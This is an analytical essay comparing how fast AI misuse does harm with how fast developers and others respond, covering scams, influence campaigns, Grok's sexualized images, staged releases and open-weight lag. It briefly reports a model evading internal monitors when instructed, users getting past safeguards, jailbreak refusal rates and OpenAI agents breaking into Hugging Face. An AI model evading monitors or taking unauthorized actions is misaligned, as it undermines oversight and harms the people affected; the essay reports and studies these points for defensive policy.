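A developer is unlikely to investigate a quick impersonation in time to stop it. The fraudster may need the model for only a few minutes, and a request to read out a sentence about an urgent invoice looks harmless. The developer can help by refusing to clone a voice without proof of the speaker's consent. After that, whether the model is hosted or open, the outcome depends mainly on the payment system.

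Hosting makes more difference to investment scams, because the fraudsters use the model repeatedly. They conduct thousands of conversations at once, a pattern that a developer can look for over weeks or months. Suppose a gang has 200 victims who each pay $10,000 a month for six months, and the developer bans its accounts after two months. The ban prevents $8 million in losses if the gang can't continue without the model, but only about $67,000 if the gang needs just a day to switch to an equally good open model.

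As with hacking, hosting a model does much less to prevent fraud once criminals can download one that is equally good. Until then, publishing the weights would give up the developer's best chance to interrupt slow scams, though banks could still respond to victims' complaints with more call-backs and longer holds on payments.

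## Influence campaigns and sexual imagery

The harm from an influence campaign is gradual and hard to measure. Fraud victims can usually say what they lost and when, but people who have read propaganda often can't say whether it changed their minds. By contrast, sexual images made without a person's consent, and all sexual images of children, cause plain harm as soon as somebody makes or shares them, so detecting them afterwards can only limit how far they spread.

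### How long campaigns last and whom they reach

AI developers often rate the influence campaigns they remove on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A campaign in category 1 stays on one platform and reaches no real community, while one in category 4 has placed its material in mainstream media. The scale measures how far material has spread, not whether anyone believed it.

The table shows four campaigns from OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, and Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (all 2026).

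| Campaign | Earliest dated sign | Developer's report | Reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian accounts promoting a dubious think tank | Website, February 2025 | August 2026 | Few views per post, but 10,000–20,000 followers on most of its Telegram channels | 3 |
| Comments defending an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Facebook pages, October 2025 | February 2026 | A few hundred followers per page, and some articles in regional news outlets | 4 |
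| Chinese accounts attacking US technology policy | X accounts, late 2025 | June 2026 | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| Commercial platform aimed at voters in Malaysia | Fake news site, May 2026 | September 2026 | About 1,000 fake accounts, with no sign of reaching real communities | 2 |

The gaps between a campaign's first dated sign and the developer's report range from about 4 to 18 months. They only roughly indicate how long the campaigns ran, because a campaign can start before its first dated sign and a developer can ban the accounts well before publishing its report.

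Detection can lag behind evidence that is already public. On September 11, 2025, the French agency's news sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic removed the agency's account at least 11 weeks later.

Influence campaigns seem to have more trouble getting an audience than producing text. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, produced seven tweets with a single request to ChatGPT. OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views, on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least popular had 57 views, on an account with 827 followers. The same model wrote both tweets, so the difference in views probably came from the accounts.

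Refusing to help an influence campaign has limited effect when its operators can use other models. In mid-October 2025, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's other reports described running Chinese open-weight models on local machines. The user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The material OpenAI could find had hardly any viewers, and no video had more than four views.

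Banning a user may also leave finished material in circulation. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 300 false news stories and wrote a program to schedule the resulting videos on YouTube a month ahead. Even if Anthropic had banned every account within a day, a month of videos could still have appeared unless YouTube stopped them.

### Whether the campaigns change minds

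DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers it an open question whether these campaigns influence public opinion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies, even though any political campaign or intelligence agency could use it.

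The lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring, because a campaign that persuaded people in private messages would leave few public traces. Anthropic found one operation, linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK, that had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist. The agent then impersonated him in live political conversations with his contacts.

Conversation is also where AI does best in experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British political issues in writing with either an AI model or a human persuader. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Professional canvassers shifted people's views by 6.9 points on a 100-point scale, and elite competitive debaters shifted them by 8.3. The AI models beat the canvassers by 5.9 points and the debaters by 4.6.

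Much of the advantage came from volume. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A developer could impose the same limit on a hosted model, but slow, 50-word answers would ruin it for most other uses.

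When the researchers asked people about their political views again five to ten months after the original conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate test, AI increased charitable donations by over three times as much as professional canvassers did, with both measured against a neutral conversation.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Two other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the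 open conversation.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Their reasoning is convincing for fake accounts that approach strangers. Suppose a campaign reaches a million people and one in a thousand agrees to a conversation. With an effect of 21 percentage points, those 1,000 conversations would change about 210 minds.

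The result is less reassuring if the person running the campaign controls a popular chatbot. If the 1-point effect held for ten million users, about 100,000 of them would change their minds without knowing why. The developer's monitoring would be little help if the developer, or someone inside the company, were responsible.

### When the deadline is an election

An election gives an influence campaign a single moment of harm to compare with the time to detection, which most campaigns lack. Before Moldova's parliamentary election on September 28, 2025, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude in his work and spread fabricated claims about the country's president. Anthropic published its report about a year after the vote. Such a report can help prevent later campaigns, but it came too late to inform voters in that election.

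Suppose a developer needs 40 days to find and ban an influence campaign. If the campaign starts 100 days before an election, the ban stops it with 60 days left. If it starts 30 days before, the ban comes 10 days after the vote, too late to affect the result.

Campaigners also benefit from starting late because persuasion fades. If the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured shrank at a constant rate over ten months, it halved about every 110 days. A conversation six months before the vote would then keep about a third of its effect on election day, while one a week before would keep 96%. The effect may actually fade faster at first, which would make a late campaign even more attractive.

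However, campaigners who need an audience usually have to start early. The software behind the Malaysian campaign made new accounts behave normally for a while before using them. Investigators may be able to spot this preparation months before the most important messages go out. State media and established networks such as Rybar already have an audience, so they can wait until the final week.

A developer could act on weaker evidence as the vote approaches. But that is also when wrongly banning a genuine political group would do the most damage, because the group would have no time to appeal.

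### Why new images escape matching

Social media sites can block many sexual images they have seen before. They compare each upload with a list of digital fingerprints, called hashes, of those images. In a simple version, software shrinks a picture to an 8-by-8 grid and records whether each square is lighter or darker than the average, which gives 64 ones and zeros. A resized copy might differ from the original in three places, and an unrelated picture in about 32. The site can therefore treat any picture with only a few differences as a copy and block it without human review.

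Fingerprint matching works only after somebody has found the first copy of an image and added it to the list. An image generator can produce a new picture of the same person each time, with a fingerprint that matches nothing on the list, so the time to detection starts again with every picture.

Sites can also use classifiers to recognize nudity in new pictures, but a picture doesn't reveal whether the person shown consented. For children, consent is irrelevant, but the software has to estimate age from appearance, which is unreliable for teenagers and young adults.

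### The 48-hour rule

Since May 19, 2026, the US Take It Down Act has given online platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove an intimate image shared without consent. They must also remove identical copies, according to Inside Privacy's *The Take It Down Act’s Notice and Removal Requirements Enter into Effect*. The act's full title mentions "technological deepfakes". According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the act covers most websites and apps where users post their own material, and people who post such images can face criminal penalties.

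The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal rule. It sent warning letters and opened a website for complaints about platforms. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) says that the agency is monitoring compliance and investigating violations, each of which can carry a penalty of $53,088. The agency doesn't appear to have announced a penalty against a platform in the first six months, so there is little evidence yet of how well the rule works.

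The deadline limits the time to response but not the time to detection, because the 48 hours begin only when the victim, or someone acting for them, sends the request. Suppose ten people have a copy by then and the number doubles every 12 hours. After 48 hours, 160 people will have one. If the platform removed the picture after six hours, only about 14 would. In either case, the victim can't make those people delete their copies, and anyone who alters the picture enough to evade the matching can post it again.

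### Grok in the winter of 2025–26

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, can post pictures on X, Musk's social media site. According to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, users discovered late in 2025 that they could ask Grok to edit photos of people with requests such as "put her in a bikini". The dates given below for the feature and its restrictions come from The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

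| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 29, 2025 | X offers users a feature for altering real photos |
| From late December | Users flood Grok with requests to undress women and children in photos, leading to a global outcry |
| January 9, 2026 | X restricts the feature to paying users |
| January 14 | X adds technical restrictions on edits that undress people |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in the first 11 days. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) gives a separate, deliberately conservative estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women over nine days, out of more than 4.4 million images.

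The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH's AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 images in a random sample of 20,000 (65%) as sexualized. With a sample this large, chance could change the estimated total by only about 1%, so classification errors matter more. "Sexualized" is also a broader category than the intimate images the Take It Down Act covers, since it can include a person in a bikini.

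CCDH's estimate for children is less precise. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts it at 23,000 images, which corresponds to only about 100 in the sample. Chance alone could make the estimate a fifth too high or too low, but even the lower figure would be more than 18,000.

Detection should have been easy, because Grok posted the images publicly on a site with the same owner. At first, Musk reposted pictures of himself and others in bikinis. The first restriction came 11 days after the feature appeared, and the second came five days later.

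Given the public outcry, response seems very likely to have been the slow step. Detection may have been slower than it looks, because Musk may have seen only a joke and the company may have recognized the abuse later. But even if recognition took until January 3, the response still took six of the 11 days before the first restriction and 11 of the 16 days before the second.

Suppose Grok made sexualized images at a steady rate of about 273,000 a day, and X recognized the problem after one day. If X had recognized it 12 hours sooner and taken just as long to respond, it would have prevented about 136,000 images. If X had instead recognized it after one day and restricted the feature a day later, it would have prevented about 2.5 million.

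The January 14 restrictions didn't end the misuse. After CCDH published its estimate, Engadget reported that the separate Grok app could still undress people in photos. The 48-hour rule wasn't yet in force, and it would have been a poor substitute for changing the model, because at its average rate Grok would have made almost 550,000 more pictures in the two days allowed for removing one.

### Verdicts on influence and sexual imagery

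The verdicts on influence campaigns apply to a model that can write convincing posts and hold persuasive conversations, and those on sexual imagery apply to a model that can make realistic pictures of real people or children.

| Misuse | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Influence campaign with no deadline | Usually passes, because somebody can often remove the accounts before they find a large audience | Often passes, but platforms, journalists and researchers have to catch the campaign without the developer's records |
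| Influence campaign shortly before a vote | Fails if the campaign already has an audience and starts in the last weeks. May pass if it has to build one first | The same, with less chance of catching the preparation |
| Sexual imagery | Fails, unless the developer blocks the request | Fails, though platforms can limit the spread |

The conclusion about campaigns with no deadline is less certain than it looks, because it relies on reports of campaigns that developers caught, and the most persuasive campaigners may also be the hardest to catch. Still, the Takaichi campaign attracted almost no viewers even though its organizers had open models and hundreds of staff. Publishing one more model that writes good propaganda therefore seems unlikely to change much. This reasoning would not apply to a model that could build an audience by itself.

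For sexual imagery, a host's main advantage is that it can refuse a request before any picture exists. It can also correct a bad release for every user at once, as X partly did on January 14. The developer of an open model has to prevent the misuse before publishing the weights, for example by removing sexual images and pictures of children from the training data. It then has to test whether users can easily restore the model's ability to make sexual imagery.

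The argument that similar tools are already available is weaker for sexual imagery than for hacking. Open image generators had existed for years when X introduced its feature, yet users made millions of sexualized images in 11 days once they could do so by replying to a post. When estimating misuse, a developer that adds photo editing to a popular service should therefore include people who would never have installed such a tool themselves.

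## Choosing the form and date of release

A developer has to combine its judgments about many kinds of misuse into one decision about a model. The table shows whether the harm or the response usually comes first when a model gives substantial help to someone misusing it, and which part of the defence takes longest.

| Misuse | Comes first with a hosted model | Comes first with open weights | Slowest step in the defence |
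|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking through a software flaw | Harm, unless the developer blocks the work | Harm, for most organizations | Customers installing the patch |
| Ransomware | Often harm | Usually harm | The victim reacting to the first alert |
| Long-term espionage | Harm, though a response can limit it | Harm, with a later response | Noticing the spy |
| Biological weapons | Response in some cases, but not reliably | Harm, unless an outsider notices the plot | Recognizing the plot or, after an attack, organizing the early response |
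| Quick impersonation | Response if a call-back or a hold stops the money, otherwise harm | The same | The victim realizing what happened |
| Slow investment scam | Harm for the first payments, response for some later ones | The same, with fewer payments saved | The victim realizing what is happening |
| Influence campaign | Usually response, except shortly before a vote | Often response, with the same exception | Finding the accounts |
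| Sexual imagery | Harm, unless the developer blocks the request | Harm | The company's decision to act, as with Grok |

Hosting helps most where the developer can block a request. Most of the slowest steps are outside the developer's control. For example, better monitoring at an AI company doesn't make a hospital install patches sooner.

### From verdicts to a form of release

There is no established rule for choosing a form of release from these results. The questions below follow from the verdicts, and a developer should ask them in order about each serious route to harm. "Bearable" losses are those society can compensate for and learn from, as it does with most fraud.

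1. Does the model make serious harm noticeably more likely than the models attackers can already use without safeguards? If not, timing gives no reason to withhold the weights.
2. If it does, can banks, police, hospitals and other outsiders keep the losses bearable for as long as copies circulate? If so, the result still supports **open weights**.
3. If outsiders can't do this alone, can the developer do it by blocking requests, monitoring accounts and correcting the release? If so, the result supports **general hosted access**.
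4. If the developer can't do it yet, would some weeks or months of preparation be enough, either for defenders to fix their systems or for the developer to improve its safeguards? If so, the result supports **staged access**.
5. If preparation would not be enough, the developer should **withhold** the dangerous ability, or the whole model if it can't separate the two.

To answer the first question, a developer compares its model with models that attackers can use freely. A better hosted model doesn't justify publishing weights, because attackers who use the hosted one may be refused or banned.

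A model usually has several dangerous abilities, and the one that requires the most restriction should determine how the developer releases it. Take a model that writes excellent propaganda, hacks no better than the best open model and gives much better advice on growing viruses than any model attackers can download. The developer could publish the weights if propaganda and hacking were the only concerns, but because of the virology advice, it should host the model and block most virology requests. It could publish the weights only if it first removed the biological knowledge and found that users couldn't easily restore it.

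A developer can also offer different abilities to different people, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. A developer that verifies its users can give everyone the ordinary abilities and reserve hacking for security teams, so staged access applies to one ability instead of the whole model.

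Withholding a model doesn't remove all the danger, since thieves may steal the weights and the model may misbehave inside the company.

### Why defenders need a head start

Staged access lets a developer test its safeguards on a small group. It can also give defenders a head start by letting them use the new model before attackers can. A head start is most useful against hacking, because a patch keeps protecting users from the flaw it fixes once they install it. It would help much less against a pandemic, since better ventilation can take years to install. It would hardly help against sexual imagery, because nobody can add a picture to a blocking list before it exists.

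Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, use game theory to work out how long a head start should last. In their game, an AI company decides how many weeks defenders have a new model to themselves. A defender and an attacker then race over the same software flaws. Each can attempt one step a week, and the chance of success depends on the model they use.

| Step | Who takes it | Weekly chance with Claude Opus 4.6 | Weekly chance with Claude Mythos Preview |
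|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Both | 22% | 31% |
| Write an exploit | Attacker | 14% | 26% |
| Write a patch | Defender | 24% | 31% |
| Test the patch | Defender | 29% | 37% |
| Release the patch | Defender | 100% | 100% |

A step that succeeds with probability p each week takes 1/p weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, the attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7 weeks, to build a working exploit. The defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1, or about 10 weeks, to release a patch. The defender takes longer because it has more steps to complete, even though both sides are equally likely to find the flaw and the defender has better odds at each later step.

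Landolt and colleagues estimated these chances for five models. The same sum gives the average times for each model when both sides have it.

| Model that both sides have | Weeks until the exploit works | Weeks until the patch is out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 23 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |

With the two oldest models, the defender would usually finish first even though the attacker has fewer steps. The attacker takes the lead with Opus 4.5, and that lead grows to three weeks with Mythos Preview, which nearly doubles the weekly chance of writing an exploit. Landolt and colleagues compare this to a Red Queen's race, in which both sides speed up and the defender gains almost nothing.

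If the company gives Mythos Preview only to defenders, attackers keep using Opus 4.6 and need about 12 weeks to build an exploit. The patch then comes out about a week and a half before the exploit is ready, instead of three weeks after it. Withholding the model from everyone would leave both sides with Opus 4.6, and the exploit would still be ready slightly before the patch.

The head start reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it, because most customers would still be unprotected when the attack came. In the game, 11% of customers install a patch each week, so a week and a half protects only about a sixth of them. The others remain exposed for up to nine weeks after the patch comes out.

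### The 168-day window

The company in the game weighs the benefit to defenders against a penalty for each week it withholds the model from the public. Landolt and colleagues tried every window up to 48 weeks and found that 24 weeks, or 168 days, was best when the two sides were racing over two flaws.

One unit of loss equals one week of attacks on customers who have no patch. If the company releases Mythos Preview to everyone at once, defenders lose about 13.2 units, including a small amount for their own work. The 24-week window reduces this to about 9.7 units and makes attacks about a fifth less frequent. The company loses 0.05 units for each week of delay, or 1.2 in total, compared with the 3.5 units the window saves defenders.

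The figure of 0.05 is an assumption. Real costs of delay are not public, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and picked one for which the best window was neither zero nor the maximum. The conclusion that a window is better than immediate release depends partly on this choice. At a cost above 0.145 units a week, a 24-week window would be worse than immediate release, though a shorter one might still be better.

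The weekly chances of success are also uncertain because a language model estimated them. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 simulate a panel of five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, who estimated the chances from published test results. The researchers then varied the estimates at random, as widely as the panel had disagreed. For each new model, some window was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of the trials. These trials account for disagreement within the panel, but not for a mistake that all five simulated experts share.

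The length of the window is much less certain than the case for having one. In the game, the best window is 24 weeks with two flaws and 12 weeks with one. The game can handle at most three flaws, but organizations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000. Its attackers also make only one attempt a week, whereas real attackers can now write some exploits within hours. Landolt and colleagues say that their work identifies a strategy, not a precise duration.

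They also find that bigger improvements justify longer windows. This makes sense, because a model barely better than its predecessor gives attackers little they didn't already have.

### Who gets the head start, and whether they use it

The defender in this game always works on its patches, but real companies may have other priorities. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank has to repair what it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw to break in. Early access gives the bank time to find and repair flaws, and the bank's legal liability for the harm from a break-in determines how hard it works on them.

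Liability affects whether a bank will use a head start to fix its flaws. Suppose repairs costing $3 million would prevent $5 million in expected losses. A bank that had to pay for all the losses would make the repairs, but one that paid for only half would be spending $3 million to save $2.5 million, so it would leave the flaws alone however long its head start.

Holding the bank fully liable isn't always best, though. An attacker who expects quick repairs will hurry to strike first, and the bank's extra spending can then exceed the harm it prevents. A long window of early access reduces this problem because the bank can finish more repairs before the attacker has the model. Gans concludes that full liability goes well with a long window, while partial liability with a short window may be better when delay is expensive. In his model, when both sides get better at finding flaws, staged access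 is worthwhile in more situations, but the best window isn't necessarily longer.

A developer can't change banks' liability, but it can attach conditions to early access. For example, it could require partners to report how many flaws they have fixed, and it could give inactive partners' places to others.

A larger group of partners protects more software but is more likely to leak. Suppose each partner has a 0.1% chance per month of letting attackers use its account. Over 168 days, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 10 partners and 24% with 50. If the partners use the model on the developer's servers, the developer can close a leaking account once it notices, but if they have the weights, one leak ends the head start for everybody.

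### What developers have done

AI companies have delayed training or release for several reasons, and only some of the delays gave defenders a head start.

| Decision | What the developer delayed | Reason it gave | Head start for defenders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | The larger versions, over nine months | Time to study the risks | Only for selected research partners |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General access | The model's hacking ability | Yes |
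| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Some training, internal use and release | Stronger protection against misuse and against unauthorized actions by the model | Only for the most advanced hacking abilities |
| Next Claude model, November 2026 | The start of training, by at least six weeks | Better security for the weights and better alignment | No |
| Other new Claude models, November 2026 | General release, until safeguards improve | Misuse classifiers below Anthropic's standard | No |

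OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages so that it could learn from each version before publishing the next. Before releasing the larger versions to the public, it shared them with selected research partners, who studied misuse and detection. Other defenders got each version on the same day as the public.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the clearest example of a head start. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected partners early access to look for flaws in their software. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws before the model's public release, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that at least one partner used its time well, but weaker evidence about safety, because nobody knows how many of the flaws attackers would have found.

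A head start can also end sooner than the developer intends. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* says Anthropic was justified in introducing its Fable and Mythos models cautiously, but reports that users apparently got past the safeguards shortly after the public release. Anyone who knew how could then use abilities that Anthropic meant to keep from them.

OpenAI's decisions about Astra were mainly about its own safeguards. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the model and would slow its development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

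OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons for these pauses and sets an unusually explicit time limit. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes when its monitoring system detects worrying activity by a model in training or testing. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The two steps together take up to an hour, which might be just fast enough, since Claude took between one and four hours to get into one target in the 2025 espionage campaign.

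The hour begins only when the system detects something. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instruct it to. Activity that evades them could continue indefinitely.

On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for hacking, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen and test its protections. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving prohibited hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. An attacker who made ten independent attempts against Astra would still have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, so OpenAI also relies on classifiers and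 account monitoring.

OpenAI released Astra to the public on September 3, 27 days after its first warning. It offered the advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. These defenders have an advantage while the restrictions hold, but OpenAI didn't set aside time for them to patch their systems before the general release.

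In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, explains that the start moved from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, also report a delay to training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, incorrectly describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release.

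The confusion probably arose because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays in the same essay. Johnson quotes him as saying that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company separately limited its employees' use of one model while it tested and strengthened its controls. Neither delay had a stated length of six weeks.

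Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the training delay. He had set out his general reasoning two months earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argues for slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up." That argument compares the progress of models with the progress of safeguards, while the timing test compares one attack with the response to it. The two are connected because better security for the weights makes theft less likely, and a theft would leave Anthropic unable to detect or stop misuse of the stolen copy.

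Google's recent staged release was much shorter. Google gave partners Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, and released it to the public on October 13 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Thirteen days may be enough to find an obvious weakness in the safeguards, but it is too short for most organizations to patch their systems, which typically takes 43 days.

### How open models limit the window

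A head start ends early if attackers can download an equally capable model from another developer. The developer of a closed model therefore needs to know how far open models lag behind its own.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares models on an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. In October 2026 the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

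For general ability the lag is shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score and finds the first public closed model that matched it. When the weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4, the matching closed model was 64 days old. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out.

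A developer planning a window should use the lag on the day an open model comes out, because that is when attackers can catch up. Epoch AI's figure dates from more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, so the lag at publication was at least a month shorter, or about five to six months. This is closer to an estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag for the open models AISI tested in 2026 at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI describes this lag as preparation time for defenders.

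The next table shows how much of a 168-day window would be useful if an equally good open model appeared after each of these lags.

| Lag | Days | Useful share of a 168-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 64 | 38% |
| AISI's shortest estimate for hacking | About 120 | About 70% |
| Epoch AI's shortest estimate for hacking | About 180 | All of it |

The 64-day figure may understate how much time defenders could have. Raschka counts from the day a closed model became public and notes that companies may have had equally good private models earlier. If a developer shares a model with defenders before its public release, the defenders gain those extra weeks too.

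Mythos Preview is a partial test of the 168-day figure. A window of that length beginning in April would have lasted until at least mid-September. By early September, attackers could already download GLM-5.3, which had built almost as many working exploits as Mythos Preview in one test. Mythos Preview still had a higher score on Epoch AI's broader index, so defenders kept some of their advantage.

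No company can extend its window by itself once a competitor publishes a comparable model. Open-weight developers therefore have a special responsibility, because whoever publishes the first open model to reach a new level of hacking ability cuts short the preparation of every defender still working on patches.

### When to end a window

A window of exclusive access should end when another week would cost more than it saves. Suppose each week of access initially prevents $10 million in expected damage, and this amount halves every four weeks as partners fix the worst flaws. If the delay costs everyone else $2 million a week, the developer should release the model after about nine weeks, when the two amounts are equal. If the delay costs $500,000 a week, the window should last about 17 weeks. If an equally good open model appears in week six, further waiting prevents almost no damage, so the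 window should end then in either case.

Nobody will know these amounts precisely, so the developer needs conditions it can check. Three conditions together would justify ending a window on hacking abilities.

- **Users have installed the important patches.** It isn't enough for partners to have written them.
- **Partners are finding few new serious flaws.** This counts only if they are still searching.
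- **The public version's safeguards have survived serious attempts to break them.** The developer should also have rehearsed correcting the release, since a safety case depends on how long that takes.

The condition about installation matters because a fix can help attackers before it reaches users. Firefox is open-source software, so anyone can read a change to its code before the next version comes out. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. A developer that ended a window on the day partners finished their patches would release the model when many users were most exposed.

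The developer should also announce the latest date on which partners' exclusive access will end, and require a specific reason for any extension. Partners benefit from having a model that their competitors lack, so they may always find a reason to ask for more time. Meanwhile, everyone else bears the wider harms of the delay.

After the release, the developer can check whether the window was about the right length.

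| Observation | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Attackers exploit flaws that partners had found but users had not patched | The window was too short |
| Attackers use the model to find serious flaws that partners missed | The window was too short, or the group of partners was too small |
| Partners found almost nothing new in the last month | The window was too long |
| Attackers had an equally good open model while most defenders were still waiting | The window was too long |
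| Partners rarely used the model | The developer chose the wrong partners or gave them too little reason to act |

A long window can leave smaller defenders worse off than attackers. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Both points seem right, and together they are a reason to admit more defenders during the window rather than end it early or restrict it to a few large companies.

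A wave of disclosed security flaws can be hard to interpret. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in October 2026 that strained the specialists who respond to attacks. Lambert had previously seen the lack of attributed attacks as a reason to doubt the case against open models. He now thinks the strain "seems like the system working", because more people are trying to patch the internet. Such a wave could also mean that attackers are forcing defenders to hurry. To tell the difference, a developer would have to find out how many of the flaws attackers had used before the patches came out.

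A month without detected problems after a release is weak evidence that the window was long enough, because spies typically remain undetected for about four months. A developer that ended a window in September might not learn until January that this was too soon.

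## When timing should not decide

The timing test compares how fast misusers do damage with how fast other people stop them. It leaves out how severe the damage could be, what the public loses while it waits for a model, and whether waiting protects anyone. Any of these can justify releasing a model that fails the test or withholding one that passes.

### When an equal model is already public

If attackers can already download an equally capable model, holding back another one protects almost nobody, however slow detection would be. OpenAI made this comparison for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published in 2025, after retraining the model to be as dangerous as its staff could make it. According to the *gpt-oss model card*, on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the retrained version without any special training. Nobody can monitor private copies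 of gpt-oss, so the timing test alone would have favoured keeping the model on OpenAI's servers, but that would have denied attackers very little. The retrained model also stayed below OpenAI's "High" category for biology, so the decision didn't depend on the comparison alone.

The argument is riskier when a company uses it to weaken its safeguards. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the 13 organizations with published safety frameworks compared their models' risks with those of competitors' models. Some of these frameworks let a company relax its protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker protections. For the total risk of misuse to stay the same, people who misuse models would have to know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both.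 Williams and colleagues doubt that the first two conditions hold and consider the third unlikely.

Suppose 100 people want to misuse a popular hosted model, and 30 of them know about an equally good open model and can run it. If the host drops its safeguards, it gives new help to the other 70. Grok's photo editing seems to have reached many people like those 70.

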